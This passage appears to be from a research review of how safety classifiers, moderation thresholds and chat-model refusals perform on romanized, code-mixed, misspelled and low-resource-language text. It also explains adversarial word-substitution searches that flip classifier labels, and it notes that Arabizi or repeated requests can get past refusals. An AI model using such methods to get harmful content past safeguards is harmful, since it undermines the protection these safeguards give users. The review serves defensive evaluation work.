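Of the 698 safe test prompts, 576 are complaints about products. Kabir and colleagues used templates to turn negative reviews from an online shopping dataset into questions to customer service. A rule that labeled every complaint safe and everything else unsafe would miss no unsafe prompts. It would wrongly flag the other 122 safe prompts but still be right on 94% of the test set. A classifier could therefore reach a miss rate near zero by recognizing the complaint templates, without learning much about harm.

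The classifier did learn more than that. It made no errors on the complaints in any form, so all its false alarms came from the other 122 safe prompts. The crude rule would have flagged all 122. Judging from the published scores, the classifier flagged about 17 of them in Bangla script (roughly 14%) and about 24 in Latin letters (roughly 20%). Romanization appears to raise the false-alarm rate, and even 14% is much higher than the roughly 2% one gets by including the complaints.

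LinguaSafe, another of the source datasets, is a harder test because its prompts cover all four severity levels. The classifier labelled 78.3% of them correctly in Bangla script and 72.8% in Latin letters, while the chat models averaged 36.4% and 27.1%. But the classifier had trained on other LinguaSafe prompts, and the chat models were given only one-word descriptions of the levels. Even the version trained only on Bangla script, which processes Latin letters very poorly, had a higher macro-F1 on romanized prompts than five of the six chat models. Much of the classifier's advantage must therefore come from learning how each source assigns its labels.

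The obvious next test is to train the classifier on five of the sources and test it on the sixth, using ordinary questions from Bangla speakers as the safe prompts. BanglaShield is evidence that training on romanized text reduces the drop in performance that romanization causes, but until someone runs this test, it is weaker evidence that the classifier would work in a live service.

The chat models flagged at most 4.3% of safe prompts in any form, but most of those prompts were complaints about faulty or disappointing products. The models' false-alarm rate on everyday questions about medicine, religion or the police could be much higher.

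### Six ways of writing Bangla

Hassan and Hossain tested a wider range of forms, using 354 prompts in standard, romanized, code-mixed, misspelled and dialectal Bangla, and in *Banglish*, which is romanized Bangla with English words. Programs generated every form except dialect from the same starting prompts. Across all six forms, Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version missed 44.8% of unsafe prompts and flagged 13.3% of safe ones. Nvidia's Nemotron guard missed 58.3% and flagged 35.6%. These results are not separated by form, so it is unclear how much of the weak performance on Bangla comes from romanization or misspelling.

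Some of the misses counted against the two guards may also be defensible. For example, Hassan and Hossain label as unsafe a prompt that asks what protection a chat model has against attempts to extract its hidden instructions. Many operators would want the model to answer that question.

The paper's own guard missed 11.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 20.0% of harmless ones. It is a simple statistical model that adds up weights for short sequences of letters and words. It also receives a label for each prompt's written form, which a live service would have to work out. It probably does well partly because its training and test prompts come from the same sources and follow the same patterns.

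Hassan and Hossain report results for each form of the request when their guard screens prompts for a chat model. The table shows these results for the smallest TigerLLM, which refused almost nothing without the guard, so nearly all the refusals are due to the guard.

| Form | Unsafe prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Bangla | 7.3% of 41 | 33.3% of 30 |
| Romanized | 7.3% of 41 | 26.7% of 30 |
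| Banglish | 12.5% of 16 | 33.3% of 15 |
| Code-mixed | 13.0% of 23 | 35.3% of 17 |
| Misspelled | 9.8% of 41 | 43.3% of 30 |
| Dialectal | 7.1% of 42 | 60.7% of 28 |

Romanization does not measurably reduce this guard's performance, which is consistent with BanglaShield's finding that training on romanized text removes most of the performance loss. On unsafe prompts, the differences amount to one or two prompts per form.

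Overall, the guard stops 39% of safe prompts, about twice the 20% it flags as unsafe, because prompts it marks as uncertain also go unanswered. It stops safe prompts somewhat more often when they are misspelled than when they are in standard spelling, and most often when they are in dialect. The dialect comparison is unpaired, however. Those prompts come from a collection of regional hate speech, so even the safe ones may be angrier or touch on more sensitive subjects than the rest.

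### Mixed Tamil and English in a moderation queue

In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) studied moderation when a service can also send a post to a human reviewer. They used a program to rewrite labelled English texts about identity groups, once as a mix of Tamil and English in Latin letters and once in Tamil alone. Each version of the test set has 3,017 items.

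Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues trained mBERT to detect hate speech in English. Their system allows posts that score below 0.031, flags those above 0.80 and sends the rest to review. They chose these thresholds on a separate set of 738 English items to keep reviews to a minimum while allowing no more than 5% of hateful posts and flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones. They then kept the thresholds fixed.

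| | English | Tamil-English mix | Tamil only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Decisions that differ from the English version | | 26.5% | 55.7% |

Mixing the languages changed more than a quarter of the decisions, and all three changes in the error and review rates were significant by McNemar's test. The rate of missed hate fell, however, so anyone looking only at that rate would conclude that the classifier had improved.

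The fall comes from the very low threshold for allowing a post. Only posts that the classifier rates as almost certainly harmless pass without review, and few posts in unfamiliar language get that rating. In the mixed version, 79% of the hateful posts that the service had allowed in English went to review, and only 12% were flagged.

The published rates at which decisions changed allow a rough estimate of what happened to the rest. The share of hateful posts flagged automatically fell from about 85% to 80%, while the share of harmless posts sent to review rose from about 16% to 40%. Human reviewers made up for the hate the classifier no longer flagged, but they had to check many more harmless posts. If the service had allowed everything scoring below 0.80 instead of sending it to review, the share of hateful posts missed would have risen from about 15% to 20%. The same scores can therefore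 look like over-flagging or under-flagging, depending on the thresholds.

The added false flags may come from English words left in the mixed text. One harmless text states that Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group. The service allowed it in English but flagged the mixed version, which keeps "Pacific Islanders" and "racial group" in English and puts a Tamil word between them. A classifier trained on English hate speech might flag the name of a group without correctly interpreting the harmless words around it. This would also explain why false flags did not rise for Tamil alone, where the names are presumably in Tamil as well. Nobody has tested this idea, but replacing the group names with neutral nouns in both versions would test it.

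Tamil alone mostly increased uncertainty, raising the share of posts sent for review to 63.7%. The small fall in false flags was not significant. A service that handled Tamil this way would miss little hate but would need people to check nearly two thirds of all posts. Decisions on those posts would also take longer, and much of that burden would fall on Tamil speakers.

Other classifiers behaved differently under the same procedure. MetaHateBERT, which Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues used without further training, flagged 2.9% of harmless posts in English and 43.6% in the mixed version. HateBERT sent every post to review in both versions, so its decisions were stable but did not separate harmful posts from harmless ones.

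They also tried a rule that sends a post to review whenever its English and mixed-language versions lead to different decisions. On mixed posts, this cut false flags from 10.4% to 4.6% and missed hate from 1.1% to 0.3%, but raised the share of posts sent to review from 29.7% to 35.5%. In practice, an operator who receives a mixed post has no English original and would have to translate it, which could add errors.

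The rewriting was automatic here too, but with more checking than in BanglaShield. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues inspected 500 random pairs and dropped about a quarter of the rewritten texts because of poor quality or changed meaning. The remaining texts are probably cleaner than real posts. The study covers one language pair and a classifier trained on English, so the performance of a moderation model with Tamil training data might drop much less.

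### English versions of romanized prompts

*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) includes an English version of each item, which BanglaShield does not. The researchers tested 19 models on seven tasks in English and in romanized mixes of English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil. Most models scored below 50% on the mixed versions of one task, labelling text as toxic or harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.7% across all seven tasks in English and 61.2% on the most heavily mixed items.

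These results are weak evidence. Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical scores in every column of the main results and in a separate measure of how often they reply in English. Three different models would not match so exactly, so at least two sets of results are probably copying errors. Scores below 50% on a two-label task could also mean that models replied in the wrong format. The toxic texts were already heavily mixed at the lowest of the three intended levels, so they are a poor test of whether more mixing does more harm.

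Even a reliable version of this test would also need the items in Bengali script, to show how much of the loss comes from changing the language and how much from changing the script.

### Formal and casual Bengali

*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) studies *register*, the style people choose to suit a situation. Its 879 harmful prompts are written as direct English questions, English requests from someone posing as a researcher, Bengali newspaper assignments, casual Bengali messages with English words, and official Bengali correspondence. Two guard models classified the prompts. Since every prompt is harmful, a guard's miss rate is the share it doesn't flag.

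| Style of prompt | Llama Guard 4 misses | gpt-oss-safeguard misses |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| English, researcher | 48.5% | 9.8% |
| Bengali, newspaper | 3.4% | 9.9% |
| Bengali, casual | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| Bengali, official | 24.3% | 16.1% |

Both guards miss more of the casual prompts than of the newspaper ones, by about 8 points. But the casual prompts also present the request as a plea for help from a friend, so the guards may be reacting to the story as much as to the mixed language. None of the styles includes harmless prompts, so the guards' false-alarm rates are unknown.

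The official style allows a rough comparison with English. When the request claims institutional authority, Llama Guard 4 loses 41 points in English, from the direct question to the researcher's request, and 21 points in Bengali, from the newspaper assignment to the official letter. The extra drop in Bengali is therefore minus 20 points, compared with minus 3 for gpt-oss-safeguard. The two changes aren't equivalent, because the Bengali starting point is already a journalist's request and not a direct question. Still, the largest loss in the table is in English, and a test in Bengali alone would have missed it.

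The guards' verdicts differed much more on the chat models' answers to these prompts. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of the answers and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 62%, while the chat model Islam and colleagues used as a judge rated 54% at least partly harmful. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Llama Guard 4's agreement with the judge was 0.014. Islam and colleagues attribute this to a stricter threshold for calling an answer harmful, but that can't be the whole explanation. If Llama Guard 4 had flagged only answers that the judge also rated harmful, the agreement would have been about 0.27. It must have flagged many answers the judge rated harmless and passed most of those the judge rated harmful.

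## Experiments that search for a classifier's errors in Bangla and Tibetan

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the alterations before running the classifier. An automated search uses the classifier's responses to choose each alteration, so it comes closer to measuring worst-case error. Researchers have run such searches in Bangla and Tibetan, but only on classifiers that label a text's sentiment or topic, not on safety classifiers.

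### How the search works

Suppose a classifier gives "The café is wonderful and the staff are kind" a 90% probability of being positive. The search program deletes one word at a time and records how far the probability falls:

importance of a word = P(original label | full text) − P(original label | text without the word).

If deleting "wonderful" lowers the probability to 60% and deleting "kind" lowers it to 80%, their importance scores are 0.30 and 0.10. The program therefore starts with "wonderful" and tries replacing it with words of similar meaning. If "superb" lowers the probability to 45% and the only other label is negative, the label changes and the attack succeeds. If no permitted replacement changes the label, the program moves to the next word. The attack fails if the program runs out of words.

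TextFooler and BAE are common attacks of this kind. TextFooler takes its replacements from a list of words with similar meanings, while BAE uses a language model to suggest words that fit the context. Because both change words in order of importance and don't try every combination, their success rates are a lower bound on what a perfect search would find. This holds only if every successful replacement keeps the meaning, which is hard to check in Bangla and harder in Tibetan.

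The search also requires many tries. *HateBench* (2025), a test of English hate-speech detectors, found that most attacks took more than 100 queries per post. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can query the classifier freely and, usually, see its scores.

### English offensive-language classifiers in 2022

*On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers* (Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2022) used this kind of search to test five classifiers that detect abuse in English, including Perspective API. The search program used one of the other classifiers as a stand-in for the system under test, which it did not query. The researchers then measured how many of the altered tweets that system still caught.

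The table shows the percentage of offensive tweets each target caught before and after alteration, using the stand-in that lowered that percentage the most. The two test sets come from competitions in 2019 and 2020.

| Classifier | 2019 set, before | 2019 set, after | 2020 set, before | 2020 set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NULI (based on BERT) | 61 | 22 | 96 | 42 |
| Vradivchev (based on BERT) | 69 | 23 | 93 | 24 |
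| MIDAS (three combined networks) | 66 | 36 | 99 | 54 |
| Perspective API | 68 | 37 | 97 | 47 |
| List of offensive words | 54 | 35 | 82 | 33 |

Some classifiers lost more than 50 points, and one lost 69. In the 2019 set, detection fell close to zero when the stand-in and the target were the same classifier. Lacking access to the target therefore limited the damage but did not prevent it.

Some of the altered tweets may no longer have been offensive because, as Rusert and colleagues point out, an ordinary synonym for an offensive word is often milder. They had people compare 50 altered tweets with the originals. By majority vote, 31 kept the full meaning, 17 kept part of it and 2 lost it. If the same proportions held among the tweets that escaped detection, tweets that kept their full meaning would account for about 31 points of a 50-point loss, which is still large. The figure could be lower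 if the tweets that escaped were the ones whose meaning changed most.

### Five attacks on Bangla sentiment classifiers

Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest Bangla test in *destroR*. They trained five pretrained models on each of four sentiment datasets, which range from 1,957 to 35,266 items and come mostly from social media. BanglaBERT and BanglishBERT were built for Bangla, MuRIL and IndicBERTv2 for Indian languages in general, and XLM-RoBERTa for about 100 languages.

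Besides TextFooler and BAE, Ahmed and colleagues used three attacks of their own. One paraphrases the whole sentence, one translates it into English and back, and one swaps individual words. They required the altered text to score at least 0.7 for similarity in meaning to the original, as measured by the multilingual model LaBSE, and allowed the word-swap attack to change at most 20% of the words.

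They also tried to make the models more resistant through *adversarial training*, which adds altered examples to the training data. They trained some models on paraphrases, some on back-translations and some on examples from all the attacks. The table shows the percentage of correct labels that each attack could still change after this training, averaged over the five models and four datasets.

| Attack | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all attacks | Mean |
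|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 56.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 | 54.2 |
| TextFooler | 33.5 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 32.1 |
| Back-translation | 22.9 | 20.9 | 20.7 | 21.5 |
| Paraphrase | 16.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| Word swap | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

BAE was the most successful attack, changing 54.2% of correct labels even after the models had been hardened. BAE and TextFooler, the two established word-substitution attacks, did much better than the two that rewrite whole sentences. Ahmed and colleagues expected this, because word-substitution attacks search for any word that changes the label, while the other two have to produce a fluent sentence.

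It is unclear how much the adversarial training helped, because Ahmed and colleagues have not yet run all five attacks on the same models without it. Their only results for an unhardened model come from a case study of one BanglaBERT classifier. Paraphrasing changed about 13% of its correct labels, back-translation 14% to 18%, and word swaps 26% to 31%. For the hardened BanglaBERT models, the averages were 16.3%, 23.4% and 0.0%. Paraphrasing and back-translation therefore did slightly better against the hardened models. The datasets differ, so this doesn't show that the training did harm, but it gives little reason to think it helped against those two attacks.

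The word-swap attack's sharp drop in success is also hard to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that its replacement words, which come from XLM-RoBERTa, rarely fool a model trained on altered Bangla. But the case study may have used looser rules, since the published pseudocode for the attack includes no similarity check.

The differences between the three kinds of training are small. Training on all the attacks lowered BAE's success by 4.5 points compared with training on paraphrases alone. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. The models trained on paraphrases were the most vulnerable to paraphrases, which suggests that they did not learn much specific to that attack.

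### Is MuRIL sturdier than the Bangla models?

The next table shows the success rate, in percent, of four of the attacks against each hardened model. It omits the word-swap attack because that attack's success rate never exceeded 1%.

| Model | Paraphrase | Back-translation | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT | 16.3 | 23.4 | 37.4 | 58.6 |
| BanglishBERT | 18.9 | 26.3 | 39.6 | 64.2 |
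| XLM-RoBERTa | 15.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 | 50.5 |
| IndicBERTv2 | 16.7 | 21.9 | 33.0 | 57.7 |
| MuRIL | 9.2 | 12.8 | 20.6 | 40.2 |

MuRIL did best by a wide margin, and the two Bangla models did worst against three of the four attacks. Ahmed and colleagues credit MuRIL's broader vocabulary of word pieces, but they did not test this. Coverage of many Indian languages can't fully explain the result, because IndicBERTv2 also covers many of them and did about as badly as BanglaBERT.

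MuRIL's lead could also come from a tendency to predict the most common label. The smaller of the two datasets with many negative items contains comments about cricket, and 1,515 of its 2,085 items are negative. A classifier that called every item negative would be right 73% of the time, and no attack could change its answer. Ahmed and colleagues don't report the five models' accuracy on unaltered text, so it's impossible to tell whether MuRIL has this tendency.

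An earlier study, *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (Ghosh, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024), ranks the models differently. It searched for letter changes that cause misclassification in 12 Indian languages, including Bengali. One search could only swap letters that sound alike. Another could only swap letters that look alike or reorder the parts of a conjunct. A third could replace any consonant with another consonant, or any vowel with another vowel. These are the average accuracies on sentiment classification, in percent.

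| Model | Clean | Similar sound | Similar look | Any letter of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERTv2 | 93.7 | 27.6 | 46.2 | 19.4 |
| MuRIL | 85.5 | 18.9 | 23.4 | 10.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 81.4 | 23.7 | 37.3 | 17.6 |
| mBERT | 63.6 | 15.0 | 20.8 | 8.2 |

Here MuRIL scored below IndicBERTv2 and XLM-RoBERTa on altered text, although it was the most robust of the four at recognizing paraphrases. Its advantage in Bangla may therefore be limited to word changes, as opposed to letter changes, or to particular datasets. BanglaShield's safety classifier started from MuRIL, so it may not have inherited any special robustness.

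Ghosh and colleagues attribute the larger losses in the last column to the greater number of permitted replacements. This complicates comparisons between languages, because a search would have more chances to succeed in a script with many look-alike letters than in one with few, even if the two classifiers were equally robust. A larger drop in one language could therefore come partly from its script.

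Bodo had the lowest accuracy and robustness of the languages in the study. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained too little Bodo text. That would fit the idea that robustness is lower in low-resource languages, but Bodo was the only language from its family and appeared in only one of the three tasks.

### Tibetan syllables

Tibetan needs its own attacks because it puts a small mark between syllables but no space between words. A search program can easily replace a syllable but needs extra software to find whole words. In *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!*, Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2023) replaced syllables with others that appear in similar contexts. They attacked two sizes of CINO, a multilingual model that covers Tibetan, on three tasks: classifying news headlines by topic, classifying full articles by topic, and classifying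 sentiment.

Accuracy fell by 22 to 39 points, and the search's reported success rates were 64% to 76%. The larger model was not consistently more robust. The search changed fewer than two syllables in headlines, which average 16 syllables.

The success rates seem to count every changed label, including wrong answers that became right. For the smaller model, accuracy on 1,000 sentiment items fell from 74.3% to 51.9%, with a success rate of 63.8%. If c items went from right to wrong and w from wrong to right, then

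c + w = 638 and c − w = 224,

which gives c = 431 and w = 207. The attack therefore broke 431 of the 743 correct answers, or 58%, and accidentally repaired 207 of the 257 wrong ones. The fall in accuracy hides nearly half of the damage. In a test of a safety classifier, researchers would need to count changes from harmful to safe separately, since only those help someone get a harmful post through.

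*TSCheater* (Cao, Gesang and colleagues, December 2024) added an attack that replaces syllables or words with similar-looking ones. It was compared with the earlier TSAttacker and with TSTricker, which uses a language model's suggestions. The attacks were tested on eight classifiers, made by training each of four pretrained models once on headlines and once on sentiment. The table shows the range of accuracy losses in points.

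| Attack | Headline topics | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 34–36 | 16–27 |
| TSTricker | 51–57 | 29–51 |
| TSCheater | 47–57 | 28–45 |

None of the Tibetan studies ran a matching search in English, and neither did Ahmed and colleagues in their work on Bangla. The losses are large, but without that comparison they don't show whether classifiers lose more in either language than in English.

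### When a "success" changes the meaning

A search has to reject replacements that change the meaning, but the usual tools for this are weak or missing in many languages. *Beyond Weaponization* (Lent, 2025) adapted TextFooler to topic classifiers in 70 languages. It dropped the checks on part of speech and sentence meaning, because only 45 of the languages had readily available part-of-speech taggers and most had no model for comparing the meaning of sentences. In one Haitian Creole example, the search changed the Vatican's population from 800 to 106, and the label switched from geography to politics. The new label is an error because the sentence, though now false, is still about geography.

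Changing a comment's meaning can easily change its correct sentiment label. One of the paraphrases that Ahmed and colleagues counted as a success turned a short negative comment into a Bangla sentence meaning roughly "it is fine". The classifier correctly changed its label from negative to positive. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the paraphrase altered the meaning. They also warn that LaBSE can overrate the similarity of very short Bangla texts, and they have not had people check the results.

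BAE's 54.2% deserves particular caution because a word can fit a gap and still reverse the sentence's meaning, as when "the food was good" becomes "the food was bad". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) had English speakers judge word substitutions from several attacks, and they tended to disagree that the new words kept the meaning. The paper concluded that a language model's top 50 or so suggestions are not usable without a further check on word similarity. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), people rated how well altered English texts kept the original meaning, and the average was only 2.11 out of 4.

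If half of BAE's successes in Bangla were invalid, its success rate would fall to about 27%. This would be a minimum, because a search that stops at the first changed label might have found a valid replacement if it had continued. Weak tools can also make a classifier look more robust than it is by failing to suggest good synonyms. If the tools are worse in Bangla than in English, invalid successes will make the classifier look weaker in Bangla relative to English, while missed synonyms will make it look stronger.

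Ghosh and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much these changes confuse Bengali readers. Three native speakers labelled the sentiment of 50 sentences for each kind of letter change. Their accuracy fell from 94% to 80% when letters were replaced with similar-looking ones, and from 98% to 68% when the replacement could be any letter of the same type. All the altered sentences had scored at least 0.6 on an automatic similarity check, but the 30-point fall means that many of the changes still confused people. IndicBERTv2 lost 74 points on average across the languages under the same kind of change, so confusing text probably explains only part of its loss.

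### What human checking costs

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people directly whether a change preserves the meaning, and accepting it only if their average score is at least 4 out of 5. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter standard for AdvTS, a collection of checked Tibetan examples. Three annotators scored each altered text from 1 to 5, and all three had to give it a 4 or 5. To save work, a program first discarded texts in which more than about 10% of the letters had changed.

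Few of the altered texts made it into AdvTS, and all of the candidates came from attacks on one model, Tibetan-BERT. Each attack changed at least as many labels as its accuracy loss implies, which puts an upper limit on the share of candidates that were included.

| Attack | Labels changed, at least | Texts in AdvTS | Share kept, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 474 | 167 | 35% |
| TSTricker | 1,545 | 49 | 3% |
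| TSCheater | 1,465 | 377 | 26% |
| Total | 3,484 | 593 | 17% |

TSTricker lowered Tibetan-BERT's accuracy the most, so it would rank first by attack success alone, but it produced by far the fewest acceptable texts. The automatic filter probably rejected many of them, since replacing a whole word usually changes many letters. The filter would reject even a perfect synonym that is spelled differently, so AdvTS contains few examples of ordinary word substitution.

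The scoring guide is also weak because it let annotators give full marks if they noticed no change in a text's appearance or, after some thought, no change in its meaning. Replacing "not" with "now" might pass on appearance even though it reverses the sentence. For a safety classifier, it would be better to ask whether the altered text is still harmful. *HateBench* asked annotators this about 30 altered English posts and found that, apart from paraphrases, 71% to 100% remained hateful, depending on the attack.

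Three versions of CINO averaged between 55.7% and 57.3% accuracy on AdvTS. The search targeted a different model, so these scores measure how well the altered texts work against other models. On headlines, the middle-sized version scored 48%, compared with 67% on the full set of unaltered headlines in the earlier study. The true loss could be larger than 19 points, because AdvTS contains only texts that Tibetan-BERT originally classified correctly, and these may be easier than average. Scores on the original wording of the same 593 texts would give the true loss.

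Without the automatic filter, three annotators would have had to make more than 10,000 judgments to produce those 593 texts, or about 18 for each text kept. Cao and colleagues deliberately avoided sensitive tasks. To build a similar collection for a safety classifier, Tibetan speakers would have to read large numbers of harmful posts and reject most of them.

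## What chat models' refusals show about altered text

Most research on AI safety in languages other than English tests whether chat models refuse harmful requests, not whether classifiers flag them. Some of this research covers altered text, so it can help fill gaps in the research on classifiers. This evidence is indirect, though, because researchers have to interpret a chat model's reply before they can count it.

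When a chat model doesn't refuse a harmful request, it may have given harmful help, or it may have misread the request and answered a different one. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 harmful requests, helps with 10 and gives irrelevant replies to the other 60. The attack success rate is 70% if every reply except a refusal counts as a success, but 10% if only harmful help counts.

A model can also look safer than it is because it handles a language poorly. Azime and colleagues warn that in low-resource languages, a reply too garbled to be useful can be mistaken for a refusal. Even a clear refusal differs from a classifier's label.

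### Do models refuse less in low-resource languages?

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. The test has only 14 requests, so one changed reply moves a refusal rate by about seven percentage points.

A much larger test gave mixed results. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial models at up to four randomness settings each, for 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, giving 1.9 million replies, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply was safe. English was the least safe language for 22 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

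The 61 configurations are not independent, because different settings of the same model behave alike. With one setting per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. On a second set of prompts, English was the least safe for 22 of 53 configurations, but these included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than on the first set. The pattern therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model.

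A model that can't read Javanese might appear safe in that language, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check Grok's replies for signs of incomprehension.

| Language | Unsafe replies | Replies showing incomprehension | Unsafe replies, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

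Such obvious incomprehension can't explain Grok's results. But the check would miss subtler cases, because any refusal of a harmful request counted as a sign of understanding, even if the model had recognized only one alarming word.

Zhang and colleagues also separated several causes of unsafe replies with *item response theory*, a method from exam scoring that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. The probability that model j replies safely to prompt i in language L is

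P(safe) = σ( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL) ] ),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the language's overall difficulty is γ, and τ is any further difficulty of that prompt in that language. The multiplier α reflects how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

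This scale helps with the problem of unequal starting scores. If α is 1, adding 1 to the difficulty lowers a 95% chance of a safe reply by 8 points, to 87%, but lowers a 50% chance by 23 points, to 27%. Researchers could fit a similar model to a classifier's results, with the written form in place of the language, to estimate which items romanization makes harder.

By this measure, 44% of the prompts outside a fixed reference set were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Native speakers checked the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts, and Zhang and colleagues traced six of the largest gaps to severe mistranslations. In one, a request about stealing a car had become a question about warming one up. Answering that question is harmless, but the benchmark can count the answer as unsafe. Overall, though, translation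 quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

Replies also varied more between tries in low-resource languages, so a person who repeats a request in one of them may have a better chance of getting past a refusal than the average rate suggests.

### Weak refusal signals in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reach a bleaker conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on machine-translated harmful prompts that native speakers had corrected and then adapted to local usage.

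Their main measure is the models' internal activity. For each model, they took the average activity on harmful English prompts and subtracted the average on safe ones. Earlier research links the resulting *refusal direction*, r, to whether a model refuses. They did the same in each African language and calculated how much of the English direction remained:

retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English).

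The share was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama 3.1, at 27%.

However, the safe prompts were not translations of one another. The Twi prompts, for example, came from a collection of translated sentences, while the English ones came from a dataset of safety prompts. The direction calculated for Twi therefore reflects differences in topic and style as well as harm. Translating one set of safe prompts into every language would remove this problem.

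Oppong and colleagues also calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with one of several stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry". It averaged about 1%. They give no figure for English prompts, so this doesn't show whether the probability is lower than in English. Models could also refuse often in other words. Even if each token of a five-token phrase has a 40% chance of following the ones before it, the whole phrase has a probability of only about 1%.

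The weakest languages also differ between the two measures. Stock refusals were most likely in Hausa, at 3.6% compared with about 0.2% in the other three languages, but Hausa retained almost none of the English refusal direction.

Native speakers who read the replies found repetition, copied prompts and corrupted Amharic script. Qwen2.5 answered one Twi request in French, with a comment that the request seemed to be in Wolof. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that such problems may lower the refusal scores. Their results are good evidence that small open models handle these languages badly, but weaker evidence that the models understand harmful requests and fail to refuse them.

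| | Zhang and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 commercial models | Three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Low-resource languages | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili |
| Prompts | Translated from English | Translated from English, then adapted to local usage |
| Score | Safety of the written reply | Internal activity and the probability of stock refusals |

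Both sets of results could be right, given these differences. Commercial models may handle Swahili well enough to refuse harmful requests in it, while small open models may not. Neither study altered the text, so neither shows whether misspelling or romanization would widen the gap.

### Fewer successful attacks in Latin letters

Romanization appears to make chat models safer in one large benchmark. *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages. Attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time in native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% in a mixture of the two.

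The prompts behind these figures combine harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text with the kind of pressure that attackers use. The model has to reply in a fixed format, stating whether it refuses, complies or abstains, and complying counts as a successful attack. A reply that breaks the format counts as abstaining. Romanized text could therefore lower the success rate by confusing the model into breaking the format, without improving its judgment of harm. When the models could reply freely, at least 93% of the attacks succeeded, which is unsurprising for harmless tasks.

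It is unclear how much of the fall comes from abstentions. Sarvam 1, a model built for Indian languages, has a published success rate of 96% and an abstention rate of 85%. These can't both be shares of the same replies, so Pattnayak and Chowdhuri must have calculated them differently or made an error.

A false alarm from a classifier is the closest equivalent of a chat model refusing a harmless task. An operator would not count Llama Guard 3's extra false alarms on romanized Bangla as a safety improvement.

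### Lost refusals, but little harmful help

*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) found the opposite effect on refusals in a test that gave ten open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the same 200 harmful requests in six written forms. The forms included Arabizi, an informal way of typing Arabic in Latin letters and digits with no standard spelling; ITRANS, a fixed system for writing Hindi in Latin letters; and leetspeak, which replaces some English letters with digits. A language model sorted the replies into four groups. The percentages here are averages over the ten models, rounded to whole numbers.

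| Written form | Refusal | On topic | Off topic | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Arabizi | 25% | 5% | 64% | 6% |
| Hindi script | 93% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| ITRANS | 32% | 9% | 58% | 2% |
| English | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 48% | 0% | 52% | 0% |

Refusals of Arabic requests fell by 68 percentage points when the requests were written in Arabizi, but most of the lost refusals became off-topic text, and on-topic replies did not become more common. A second model checked the on-topic replies and found specific, usable harmful content in 116 of all 12,000 replies (1.0%). In Arabizi, about 75% of replies were not refusals but only 0.75% contained such content, so counting every non-refusal as a successful attack would exaggerate the harm about a hundredfold.

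The replies were limited to 96 tokens, so some may have ended before reaching anything harmful. In a smaller test with a limit of 256 tokens, still only 1.5% of replies contained specific harmful content.

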